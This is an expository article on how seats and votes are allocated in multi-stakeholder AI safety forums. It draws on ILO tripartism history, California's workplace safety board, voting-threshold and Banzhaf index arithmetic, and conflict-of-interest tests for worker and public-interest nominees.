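# Seat allocation and representation limits in multi-stakeholder AI safety forums

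## What a multi-stakeholder forum is and what a seat in it gives

A multi-stakeholder forum is a standing body in which organised groups with different interests advise on rules or help make them. Each group that has its own seats is a constituency. In AI safety the usual constituencies are the companies that build AI systems, the workers whose jobs those systems change, the wider public, and experts independent of the other groups. A government often convenes the forum and sometimes sits in it. Labour policy has long used this idea. Since 1919 the International Labour Organization, now a United Nations agency, has divided its votes among governments, employers and workers, an arrangement known as tripartism.

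The term "multi-stakeholder" covers very different bodies. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, reserve it for cases where at least two classes of actor govern a public matter together, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. The classes they list are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society. Authority can be spread evenly, as with voters who have one vote each, or unevenly, as with the branches of a government. An arrangement where one party commands and the others obey does not qualify, because the others are only being governed. *Use and Abuse of MSism* describes a looser usage, in which one primary party consults the rest and then decides alone. Most government advisory committees fit only this looser sense.

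Even the stricter definition requires little about who must be present. In September 2026 President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says creates no legal requirement. Officials and signatories met again on 3 December to set dates for the audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A state and some firms already make two classes of actor, so with a few procedural rules the meetings would arguably qualify, even with no union or consumer group taking part.

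### Regulators, trade associations and citizens' assemblies

A regulator has legal power to make rules, inspect and punish, and its officials answer to a government or legislature. A forum may hold some of that power. For instance, a board with labour and management seats adopts California's workplace safety standards, while a separate division enforces them and a third body hears appeals, according to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *About OSHSB*.

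A trade association has organised members and a shared agenda, but its members all belong to the same stakeholder group. The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest example in AI safety, despite its name. Founded in 2023, it is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the American tax category for business leagues. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires evidence that an applicant can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. That test would keep the membership industrial whatever the founders intended, because no union or patients' group can meet it.

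Six companies comparing notes on biological or cyber risks may still well produce better tests than any one of them would alone. But members pursue both safety and commercial interests through the same organisation. In April 2026, City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using it to share information about rivals who train cheaper models on the outputs of theirs. At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds and said it would consult civil society. Outsiders on such a board would have had a voice, but the companies would have kept control.

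Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch an industry body that would set standards for others to follow, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. It would cover testing before release, incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and that the new authority would have no such supervisor.

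Unlike a forum, a citizens' assembly is made up of ordinary residents, usually drawn by lot so that the group resembles the population. They speak for themselves over a limited number of sessions. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) points to the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels. Assembly members have no organisation to report back to and usually no staff to read a 200-page draft, whereas forum members normally have both.

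### What a seat can carry

At minimum, a seat gives a member early access to drafts, data and plans. The next level is the right to comment before a decision. Members who help with drafting can shape the text that everyone else debates. A vote counts towards adoption, and a veto lets one member or group block a proposal. Some proposed schemes tie these levels of influence to risk. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes public comment and hearings for low-risk uses of AI, citizen panels and stakeholder workshops for medium-risk uses, and formal decision-making power, including vetoes, for high-risk uses.

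A seat that only gives its holder the right to speak may add little to what outsiders already have. Anyone can address California's board at its monthly meetings, or petition it for a new standard and get a decision within six months. Advisory committees of industry, labour and public representatives generally help the staff develop proposals. A group that cares about the details of those proposals could gain more from a place on one of these committees than from another chance to speak at the hearing.

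The same number of seats can give a group very different powers. California's board and its nearest federal counterpart, the National Advisory Committee on Occupational Safety and Health, each have two labour members and two management members. The federal committee has eight other members, from the safety professions, the health professions and the public. The *National Advisory Committee on Occupational Safety and Health Membership Balance Plan*, published by the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, describes the committee's duties as "solely advisory and consultative". Even if the two labour members persuade all ten colleagues, the committee can only make a recommendation. The Secretary of Labor may also remove a member at any time.

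California's board has seven members, with two from labour, two from management, and one each from occupational safety, occupational health and the general public. The state's Labor Code, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), requires at least four affirmative votes to adopt a standard. The two labour members can therefore adopt a rule over management's opposition if two of the three unaligned members join them, subject to a check by the state's administrative law office. A vacant seat has the same effect as a vote against, because neither counts towards the four.

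The value of blocking a proposal depends on what applies if nothing passes. One evening in June 2021, the board rejected a revised set of COVID-19 rules by 4 to 3, so one switched vote would have passed them. But the rejection left the much stricter rules of November 2020 in force, and after a recess the members reconsidered and passed the revision unanimously, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cal/OSHA Standards Board passes revised COVID-19 Emergency Temporary Standards*. California law deliberately sets a default in one case: if the board fails to match a new federal standard within six months, and no state standard covers the issue, the federal one generally takes effect as though the board had adopted it.

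Advice can still matter, particularly where the law requires the decision-maker to ask for it, but that duty may not last. In July 2025 OSHA cut its construction advisory committee from fifteen members to nine, with three each for employers, employees and the public. LHSFNA's *DOL Changes Cost LIUNA a Seat at the Table*, a labour-side account, reports that a rule issued the same month ended OSHA's duty to consult the committee. Mondaq's *OSHA schedules ACCSH meeting, announces new member appointments* states that the Construction Safety Act requires consultation on standards under that Act. Both could be right if the rule removed a duty in OSHA's own regulations and left a narrower one in the statute. Agencies can also close whole committees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports that at least 20 of the 53 federal agencies with advisory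 boards terminated one or more of them in fiscal 2025. Boards that Congress had created were harder to close.

### Votes in a five-seat forum

A forum might have two industry members, two worker members and one public-interest member, who speaks for consumers, rights groups or people affected by AI. Industry and workers then have parity, meaning equal seats or equal votes. If the charter also caps the share any one constituency may hold at 40%, both groups comply, because each holds two of the five seats, or exactly 40%.

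The passing threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. A blocking minority is a set of votes large enough to keep a proposal below that threshold. If abstentions count as votes against, the smallest blocking minority is the number of seats, minus the votes needed to pass, plus one.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | What the industry pair can do alone | Result if industry and workers disagree |
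|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Neither pass nor block | The public-interest member decides |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Block | The proposal fails |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Block | The proposal fails |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four leaves the seats unchanged and within the cap, but it gives each pair a veto and takes the deciding vote away from the public-interest member. A cap prevents one group from blocking a decision alone only if it keeps every group smaller than the blocking minority. Under either threshold, industry and workers can outvote the public-interest member whenever they agree, for instance on a rule that protects jobs in the industry but harms consumers.

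The table assumes bloc voting, meaning that all members of a constituency vote the same way. With four votes needed, one industry member who votes differently can end the industry veto. How often that happens is an empirical question, but the assumption is plausible. Jenner & Block's *OSHA Advisory Committee Raises Concerns Over Agency's Respirator Standard Overhaul* (2026) reported that members of OSHA's construction committee split between employer and employee representatives when they considered changes to respirator rules in May 2026.

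### What the four parties know and what they stand to lose

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, know how they train and test those models, which safeguards have failed and what a new one would cost. Regulators lack access to much of this information, which is the best reason to give developers a seat. Developers gain from rules that match what they already do, and from rules that a smaller competitor cannot afford to follow. Strict rules can delay them, require them to disclose information and expose them to legal liability.

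After an AI system is deployed, workers see which warnings staff ignore, which checks are skipped under time pressure and which tasks the system does badly. AI could make their work safer or less tedious, but it also puts their jobs, pay and privacy at risk. Employees of AI developers may also know of hazards that management would rather not raise. Workers have had to fight for admission to these forums. More than 100 civil society organisations and unions signed a letter calling the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, a missed opportunity because it excluded workers and others directly affected by AI. Six months later, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, ten governments and the European Union endorsed "active multi-stakeholder collaboration". This did not commit them to any particular number of seats.

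Members of the public know how AI affects them as patients, parents, customers or targets of fraud, and only they can decide which risks they will accept for its benefits. Austin lists mental health effects, cyberattacks and risks to children among the harms already present, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if that meant slower development. Polls can show general preferences like this but cannot settle details such as how many days a company should have to report an incident, so the public also needs representatives who will stay to work those out.

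Independent experts can check the other parties' claims because they know how to design a test and can tell when a result does not support the conclusion drawn from it. They also have interests in research funding, reputation and access to models that only the companies can grant. *Lost in Translation* (2025) notes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI and who often have ties to its major suppliers. A professor with a developer's grant may give excellent advice, but a forum that counts her as independent has probably given industry some extra representation.

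### Why balance the seats, and who speaks for the public

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues for balance on grounds of information and legitimacy: a mixed body pools expertise, and rules gain acceptance when the people they affect had some part in making them. *The Last Vote* makes a stronger claim about information, that each group has knowledge no other group can supply. That seems right for the examples above, since a developer cannot easily find out what nurses do when a diagnostic system contradicts them, and the nurses cannot inspect the model.

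It is less clear how far real forums deliver either benefit. The Global Challenges Foundation's research review, *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2023), found a large literature but called for more research on accountability, legitimacy and who gains from these bodies. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* acknowledges that mixed membership is sometimes not enough. Its example is an open-source identity platform whose nominally multi-stakeholder community may lack the power to protect people from downstream harm.

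The main objection is that nobody elects stakeholders. They volunteer or a convenor invites them, and both routes favour organisations with money and staff. Critics add that the founders design the arrangement to suit themselves. CIVICUS's *Multistakeholderism* observes that companies join voluntarily and can leave whenever they stop liking the work. Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism* notes that each body has its own mix of members and its own decision rules. Having governments convene the forum does not solve this. The United Nations working group that defined "internet governance" in 2005 had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, but Raymond and DeNardis found that most were senior government officials and that the bodies running the internet's standards and addresses had no representatives.

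Participation can even make matters worse if it makes a decision already taken look legitimate. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes how AI companies that consult the public keep control of the agenda, often asking about a narrow feature late in development. The paper draws on Sherry Arnstein, a theorist of citizen participation, who had earlier warned that the powerful can then claim to have considered all sides while changing nothing. Companies also confuse the issue by describing wide access to their products as democratisation. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such access from a wider say over how AI is governed, and points out that the two can conflict, since a public with a real say might choose to restrict access.

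Citizens' assemblies answer part of the objection. Rose would have the public set values and priorities and leave technical implementation to experts. This division is attractive but hard to maintain, because technical choices, such as the level of risk at which a developer must halt a release, are also choices about values. Cohen and Suzor also doubt that it is easy to assemble a representative sample of the people affected by a general-purpose model, because new uses keep changing who those people are.

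The objection succeeds against any forum that claims to speak for the public as a whole. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that certain organised groups know things the rule-makers need and will be affected by the result. A forum that claims only this still needs someone accountable to voters to make or review the final decision, and outsiders need a way to challenge that decision. The forum must also be able to identify whom each member speaks for and how those people could replace that member.

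## Choosing which groups get seats and who may speak for them

Before allocating seats, the founders of a forum must decide which groups are constituencies, who nominates each group's members, and how to check that a nominee belongs to the group. Mistakes are hard to correct later because sitting members usually have a say in who else may join. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has faced all three decisions for more than a century and has not always made them well.

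### Naming the constituencies

Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's annual Conference, and only these delegates can vote. Louis (2019), in *Who Decides?*, traces objections to this back to 1919, when cooperatives felt unjustly excluded from decisions that concerned them. Around 2000, supporters of a wider membership began to speak of "tripartism +". Governments were divided over the idea, while unions and employers generally opposed it together.

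Unions' and employers' main public argument was that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are not representative. A union can state how many members it has, and those members can vote its leaders out, whereas a campaign group may speak for people who have never heard of it. Louis found that unions and employers also had less public motives. They had positions to protect, and they feared that newcomers would destabilise collective bargaining or entrench forms of work that harm workers. The workers' group in particular did not want anyone to question how representative it was.

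The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy that supports worker organisations, says informal workers, who lack most legal and social protections, make up 60% of the world's workforce. Formal unions often speak for informal workers in tripartite talks, which can dilute those workers' demands.

Groups without a vote can take part in the Conference by joining a national delegation as technical advisers, or by attending as observers with access to documents and negotiations. For the 2011 convention on domestic workers, about a dozen delegations, including those of Belgium, Brazil and Britain, brought people from associations that specialised in domestic work. Louis thinks NGOs probably had considerable influence on the convention, and many delegates valued how they drew attention to issues that unions and employers had not put first. But the members strictly limited the NGOs' speaking time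 at the start of the committee's work, and called them to order for applauding or booing amendments. Louis concludes that the NGOs did not radically change the balance of power. Their influence depended partly on whether a voting member would pass on their demands.

Domestic workers later gained a firmer position by entering the labour movement's own leadership rather than by winning a fourth set of seats. Their international federation joined the Council of Global Unions in 2025, according to the Ford Foundation.

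Patients, parents and victims of AI-enabled fraud cannot do the same, because their complaints do not make them workers or employers. Unions and employers represent most of the people affected by a rule on factory ventilation, but far fewer of those affected by a general-purpose AI model. This is the best reason for an AI forum to depart from the labour model and give public-interest members their own constituency, as the EU's advisory forum on its AI Act does for civil society.

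### Who the workers are

In an AI forum, "workers" could mean the developers' staff, the people who label data and rate outputs to train the models, or employees elsewhere whose jobs the models change. These groups have different knowledge and interests.

Developers' staff know the most about testing, but they depend on their employer for their careers, and many own shares in it. A senior engineer who takes a worker seat may give the company another vote. Staff are safer representatives when a union or elected staff body sends them and can protect them from retaliation. A forum that mainly wants their knowledge could hear them as confidential witnesses instead of giving them a seat.

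Data annotators often work through online platforms that treat them as self-employed, so defining "worker" by employment contract would exclude many of them. In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention 193, its first binding standard for platform work. It covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). OnLabor, a labour law blog, notes that the convention defines a platform worker without regard to employment status. An AI forum could copy that definition into its charter without waiting for any country to ratify the treaty.

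Employees whose jobs are changed by AI are by far the largest group, and in the United States most have no union to nominate anyone. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes that companies with 500 or more employees, which employ over half the American workforce, consult their workers collectively before deploying AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. If that happened, the bodies workers formed for these consultations could also nominate forum members. For now, a forum that accepts nominations only from unions will hear only from the unionised minority.

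Which group should come first depends on the forum's task. Staff and annotators can contribute most on testing and training, while nurses or warehouse workers can contribute most on what happens after release. If a charter reserves seats for "labour" without specifying which workers, whoever makes the appointments will decide.

### When one constituency holds opposed interests

The American argument over data centres in 2026 shows how much that choice can matter. State legislators had introduced more than 300 bills that year to restrict data centres, including proposed bans on new construction in 11 states, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026) reported that unions of electricians and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight such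 bans. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants instead backed a federal bill to pause construction until safeguards were in place, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

The building unions take this position because data centres provide much of their members' work. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reported a union official's estimate that data centres supply at least 40% of the hours worked by building trades members in central Ohio. For one electricians' branch in the Washington area, the figure was at least half. Unions also opposed a moratorium in Maine and the repeal of a tax exemption for data centres in Virginia. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' union, said that the companies would build the centres with or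 without organised labour. He may well be right, and unions can legitimately defend jobs. But a member who holds this view will vote very differently from a nurse who worries about AI on the ward.

The conflict remains if a national federation gets the seat. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, opposes a construction moratorium, and her organisation also lobbies states to stop employers using AI for surveillance of workers. In April 2026 she stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders and called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", as Futurism reported. A federation can hold all these positions because it has to keep all its members. Its delegate will probably oppose surveillance firmly and be cautious about anything that slows construction.

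A forum with two worker seats could assign one to people who build or supply AI systems and the other to people who work alongside those systems. This makes disagreement between the two groups visible and stops either from claiming to speak for all labour. But if the two worker members vote against each other while the two industry members vote together, workers will have less influence than industry despite holding the same number of seats. The split still seems worthwhile, because otherwise the appointing official would decide which workers are represented.

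### Choosing who nominates

The ILO's rule for choosing employer and worker delegates dates from the 1919 peace treaty and is still in its constitution. Each government formally nominates its country's delegates, but it must choose them in agreement with the "most representative" organisations of employers and workers, if such organisations exist. The need for agreement is meant to stop a minister from picking a friendly union leader whom no union wanted as a delegate.

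Neither text defines "most representative". Membership is a useful measure only where people are free to join a rival organisation. The official union federation in Belarus claims about 4 million members, but Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham 'social dialogue'*, an account from the independent union side, states that no independent union remains in the country. In June 2026 the European Union, in EEAS's *ILC114* (2026), pointed to the federation's strong dependence on the authorities and urged Belarus to consult organisations that were "genuine and independent" as well as representative.

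Disputes also arise in democracies. According to *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting* (Umesh, 2025), which takes the complaining unions' side, India's government broke the rule in 2025 by leaving out one union federation and an adviser nominated by another. The Conference advised India to comply in future.

An AI forum can choose from at least four methods, and can mix them.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk | Where it fits best |
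|---|---|---|---|
| Government appoints | An elected government answers for the choice | Ministers choose agreeable people | Independent experts |
| Organisations nominate | Members answer to a known group | Established groups keep newcomers out | Industry and unionised workers |
| Group members elect | Ordinary members can remove a representative | Someone must compile a fair list of voters | Company staff, large unions |
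| Lottery | Nobody can hand out seats as favours | Those chosen answer to no one | Citizens' panels, ties between nominees |

Nomination by organisations can make an election almost meaningless. Employer and worker delegates elect their members of the ILO's executive board, the Governing Body, every three years. Louis calls this vote mostly a formality because the international union and employer confederations select newcomers beforehand. Most of these members serve at least two terms, and one Mexican union leader stayed from 1954 to 1999. But long service also builds knowledge and contacts. Roy Trotman of Barbados chaired the workers' group from 2002 to 2011, although his country is tiny and he didn't come from one of the world's leading unions. A limit of two or three terms, staggered so that members do not all leave at once, would keep much of that benefit while giving other groups a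 chance at seats.

Elections are hard to run for data annotators because the platforms hold the lists of who works for them, and would control the electoral roll unless a regulator or outside auditor could inspect it. Drawing annotators by lot would need the same list. No complete list exists for public-interest seats, and membership figures are little help in deciding whether a patients' group is better placed than a digital rights group. One reasonable compromise is to publish the eligibility rules, let any qualifying group nominate, and draw lots among the eligible nominees. The organisation behind each person chosen could still recall and replace them.

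For industry and labour, the best of these methods seems to be letting organisations nominate representatives, subject to a limited government check. The government would appoint the nominee unless it published a reason for refusal that the charter recognised, such as a disqualifying financial tie.

### Refusing a delegate's credentials

Someone still has to decide whether a nominee qualifies. At the ILO, a Credentials Committee with one government, one employer and one worker member examines objections. The full Conference can then refuse a delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast, under the 1919 text published by the US State Department. If it refuses a country's worker delegate, that country's employer delegate may sit and speak but not vote, and vice versa. This gives governments a reason to send two acceptable delegates, though a genuine employer delegate can lose their vote because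 a minister chose a false union leader.

Governments hold half the votes when every delegation is complete, so employers and workers cannot reach two-thirds even if they all agree. This makes it hard for a hostile majority to expel an unpopular member, but it also lets governments protect delegates whom other governments control. From 1923, the workers' group objected at every Conference to Fascist Italy's worker delegates. Employers and governments defeated each objection, arguing that Italy had no other workers' organisation to consult.

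The employers later needed the rule themselves. The Soviet Union, which had no private employers to send, joined the ILO in 1934. In October 1936 it sent Alfred Kaulin, an official of its water transport ministry, to a maritime Conference as its employer delegate. Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO* recounts that the shipowners protested that such appointments would upset the whole balance of voting. A state that controlled its employer and worker delegates would in effect cast four government votes, while other states cast two.

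The ILO's secretariat disagreed, arguing that an employer is anyone who performs an employer's function, whether a private owner or a state. It said that public enterprises belonged to the state, which was distinct from the government. H. C. Oersted, the Danish leader of the employers, called this distinction subtle but indefensible, since the founders had wanted delegates free of government direction. In June 1937 the Soviet Union sent Nicolas Andreev, who ran a Moscow textile factory for the state.

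Oersted wanted the Permanent Court of International Justice to decide the question. He steered it to a committee in which employers held five of the fifteen seats, a larger share than their quarter of the Governing Body, so he needed only three more votes for a majority. Two worker members supported him, but the committee rejected the referral to the Court by 8 votes to 7 in January 1938. The Governing Body confirmed the rejection by 20 votes to 8.

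Politics explains the result better than the text of the rule does. Windmuller points out that governments did not want to offend a possible ally against Nazi Germany. The employers had also weakened their case by supporting the Italian delegates for so long, and some union leaders wanted revenge. A 1937 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, suggests that both groups' objections were meant mainly to exclude countries whose form of government they disliked. The question came up again with the Soviet Union in 1954. A news report from that June in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes the Conference voting to give employer delegates from seven Communist countries deputy seats on its committees, with voting rights. The chief American employer delegate threatened to recommend that his country send no more employer delegations.

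The secretariat looked at what a delegate did, while Oersted looked at who could give the delegate orders. Oersted's test is better for an AI forum because separate constituencies are of little use if one can direct another's votes. This applies both to members who work for a state-owned laboratory and to those who work for a charity that a developer set up. The charter should also send disputes to an adjudicator with no vote in the forum, so that members cannot settle them by trading favours.

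### A test for independence

If the public-interest member of the five-seat forum described earlier takes instructions from a developer, industry has three votes (60%) and can pass anything that needs a simple majority. It still complies with the cap because it formally holds only 40% of the seats.

A forum could guard against this by checking four kinds of tie between a nominee and any company that builds AI or has a large financial stake in it. Here is one possible version for worker, public-interest and independent seats:

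| Tie | Disqualifies the nominee | Calls for disclosure and case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | A current job or paid consultancy | A close relative's job |
| Equity | Shares, options or a promise of either | Holdings through a broad index fund |
| Research funding | A grant that pays the nominee's salary or main project | A grant to colleagues, free computing or special access to models |
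| Recent posts | A job or board seat in the past two years | An older post |

The rules need one exception, which would let a developer's employee take a worker seat if the forum had reserved it for company staff and an independent union or elected staff body had nominated them. The two-year limit is a judgement call. A longer limit would exclude more people who are still loyal to a former employer, but also more people who have seen frontier models tested inside a company.

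An organisation can have ties that its nominee lacks, so checking only the nominee is not enough. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI. NABTU (2026) lists "policy development" among the subjects the partnership covers, along with training and labour standards. An alliance official who held no shares and had never worked in the AI industry could pass every line of the table despite this partnership.

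An independence test limited to direct payments would also reveal little, because it would miss the unions' much greater dependence on the construction work itself. Google has given $10 million to a union-backed training programme for electricians, but the alliance's unions and their contractors spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, so the grant is less than half of one per cent of a year's spending. In August the alliance signed a further agreement with the investment firm BlackRock and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which will give it early information about planned projects, according to BlackRock (2026).

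The alliance still represents over 3 million workers and should be eligible for a worker seat. It would be a poor choice for the only worker seat, or for a seat meant for people whose jobs AI threatens. It should not hold a public-interest seat.

The American Federation of Teachers is a harder case. It accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an AI training academy. Some activists told Truthout that the union had decided this without an informed debate among its members and now puts too much effort into helping teachers adapt to AI. Yet its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders and Shuler in April to demand that the government put people before technology. The money has evidently not silenced the union, though it may influence which issues the union presses. A forum could keep the union eligible, disclose the grant and refuse any nominee who helps run the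 academy or draws a salary from it. Asking the union to withdraw from every discussion of AI in schools would go too far, because that is the subject teachers know best.

A charity that takes the same money should be treated more strictly. Many charities have no members who can vote the leadership out, so a large donor may have more influence than the people the charity hopes to help. Suppose a consumer charity gets a third of its income from two AI developers. Its director might be honest and pass the personal test, but would know before every vote that losing those donors would mean dismissing staff. The charity could still give evidence or advise the forum, but the public-interest seat should go to a group that does not depend on the developers' goodwill.

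## Dividing votes between the groups

After a forum's founders decide who may represent each constituency, they must decide how many votes each constituency gets. The ILO's founders argued over this in Paris in early 1919. Both sides predicted the effects of a given division of votes, and most of those predictions can now be checked against arithmetic and later voting records.

### The dispute of 1919

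In January 1919 British officials were drafting a plan for an international labour body. Representatives of the Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, joined the talks and helped develop the tripartite idea (Tosstorff 2005, *International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization*). The British plan already gave each country the four delegates it has today, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. A commission of the Paris Peace Conference then worked through the plan over 35 meetings.

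The commissioners felt strongly that each delegate should vote individually. Countries had traditionally voted as units at such conferences, which would have bound employers and workers to their governments' decisions. In their report, in the Office of the Historian's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919*, the commissioners explained that employers and workers had to be free to disagree with their governments if they were to trust the new body. The ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* still gives each delegate an individual vote.

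The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations opposed the British ratio and wanted governments, employers and workers to have equal voting power. They argued that workers would never accept a Conference where governments and employers together outvoted them by three to one. They also said that the ratio amounted to a veto for the states, which would make workers distrust the Conference from the start.

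The British, Belgian and other delegations replied that the Conference would not only pass resolutions but also write draft conventions, which each state would have to put before its legislature. If the Conference adopted a convention that most governments opposed, the legislatures would probably reject it, and the Conference would soon lose its influence. The delegations concluded that governments needed at least half the votes. They also expected governments to side with workers more often than against them, in which case a second government vote would help workers reach the two-thirds majority that a convention required.

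Emile Vandervelde, a Belgian socialist on the commission, told the Peace Conference that he had first leaned towards equal votes, with a single government delegate as a kind of umpire. He changed his mind after consulting Belgium's worker and employer advisers. He argued that under equal votes, the employers would need only one government delegate on their side to defeat a convention. He expected critics to answer that a capitalist state would back the employers anyway. He accepted that it would if the vital interests of the propertied classes were at stake, but he thought unions had become strong enough to win governments over on labour law.

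The commission kept the British ratio by a narrow majority. Supporters of labour were on both sides. The American delegation had argued for equal votes, and the commission's chairman, Samuel Gompers, led the American Federation of Labor. The Italians partly accepted the result because a second government seat made it easier to send someone who could speak for farming.

France and Italy had also wanted states to ratify every convention the Conference adopted, even over their legislatures' objections, subject to an appeal to the League of Nations. Combined with equal votes, this could have bound states to a convention that every government delegate had opposed. The commission rejected that proposal too and required states only to submit conventions to their legislatures. This weakens the case for 2:1:1 a little, since a government that can refuse a convention at home has less need to block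 it at the Conference.

### Two formulas at a two-thirds threshold

Suppose 30 countries send full delegations, every delegate votes, each group votes as a bloc, and a convention needs at least two-thirds of the votes.

| | 2:1:1 | 1:1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 120 | 90 |
| Votes needed to pass | 80 | 60 |
| Governments plus workers | 90 (75%) | 60 (66.7%) |
| Government votes this alliance can lose | 10 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
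| Employers plus workers | 60 (50%) | 60 (66.7%) |
| Government votes employers need in order to block | 11 of 60 | 1 of 30 |

An alliance's slack is the number of votes it holds beyond what it needs. Under 2:1:1, governments and workers have ten spare votes, so a convention still passes if a sixth of the government delegates vote no. Under equal votes they have none, so even one abstention would defeat the convention. Boockmann's *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations* explains that only yes and no votes count in the ILO's final votes. One abstaining government would therefore leave 59 votes in favour out of 89, or 66.3%, which is just below the required two-thirds.

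Vandervelde was therefore right about the employers and their one ally, and the British were right that equal votes would let employers and workers adopt a convention against the wishes of every government. But the French and Americans had a point about the veto, because governments with half the votes can block anything if they act together, which they could not do under equal votes.

Governments and employers also hold 75% of the votes between them under 2:1:1, so they can pass a convention that every worker delegate opposes, again with ten votes to spare. If each group had equal votes, the workers could stop it with the help of one government. In practice, the 2:1:1 ratio helps whichever side wants something adopted and can win over most governments. At the ILO that has usually been the workers, because a new international rule requires a convention. In an AI forum where developers wanted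 to relax an existing strict rule, the ratio would help the developers.

### Measuring power with the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures how often a group's vote is decisive. The calculation starts with every combination of groups that could pass a proposal. A group is decisive in a combination if switching its vote from yes to no would defeat the proposal. A group's index is its share of all decisive votes. No group can pass a convention alone under either formula, which leaves four combinations.

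| Groups voting yes | Decisive under 2:1:1 | Decisive under 1:1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and employers | Both | Both |
| Governments and workers | Both | Both |
| Employers and workers | Proposal fails | Both |
| All three | Governments only | None |

When votes are split 2:1:1, governments are decisive three times, and employers and workers once each. Of these five decisive votes, governments have 60% and the other two groups 20% each, which are their index values. When votes are equal, each group is decisive two times out of six, so each has an index of one third.

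By this measure, 2:1:1 cuts the workers' power from 33% to 20% and gives governments a share of power larger than their half of the votes. The French and Americans could have cited this result. It doesn't refute Vandervelde, though, because the index only measures whether an alliance can pass a proposal, not how many votes it has to spare. Governments and workers count as a winning alliance in both columns, although it would take one defector to defeat them in one column and eleven in the other.

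The index also treats every combination as equally likely. The workers' losses under 2:1:1 include the chance to join the employers and defeat all the governments. The index counts this as a loss, but a union seldom has much use for a convention that no government supports.

### When groups split

The arithmetic so far has assumed that groups vote as blocs, which is a poor assumption for governments. Boockmann cites two studies from the 1960s that found the workers' group much more cohesive than the other two. One of them, by the political scientist Ernst Haas, reported that unions and employers each tried to agree on matters of substance, while governments worked together only on procedure.

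Suppose instead that every worker delegate votes yes but governments and employers split. Let *g* be the share of government votes in favour and *e* the share of employer votes in favour. Under 2:1:1, a convention passes if 2*g* + *e* is at least 5/3. Under equal votes, it passes if *g* + *e* is at least 1. The table gives the employer support a convention would then need.

| Governments in favour | Employers needed, 2:1:1 | Employers needed, 1:1:1 |
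|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% | 20% |
| 90% | None | 10% |

The two formulas are equally demanding when two-thirds of governments are in favour. Workers can get a convention adopted more easily under 2:1:1 if more governments than that support it, and under equal votes if fewer do. In other bodies too, giving a group more votes helps a proposal only if the group's support for it is higher than the passing threshold. Vandervelde was in effect betting that more than two-thirds of governments would support the conventions that workers wanted.

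The arrangement seems to have worked. Boockmann found that in the final votes on conventions from 1960 to 1997, worker delegates cast almost no votes against and government delegates very few, though they abstained more often than they voted no. About a tenth of employers' votes were against, and no convention failed. Opposition grew in the 1990s, mostly because of two conventions, on part-time work and on what workers can claim when their employer becomes insolvent.

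These figures probably overstate governments' support for labour. By the final vote, negotiators have usually removed whatever many governments could not accept, so a yes vote is weak evidence of support for what the workers first asked for. Most conventions would also have passed under either formula. Convention 193, on platform work, passed by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch. If employers cast a quarter of those 450 votes, including all 44 no votes and abstentions, about 60% of them would still have voted yes, and the convention would have passed easily with equal votes for each group.

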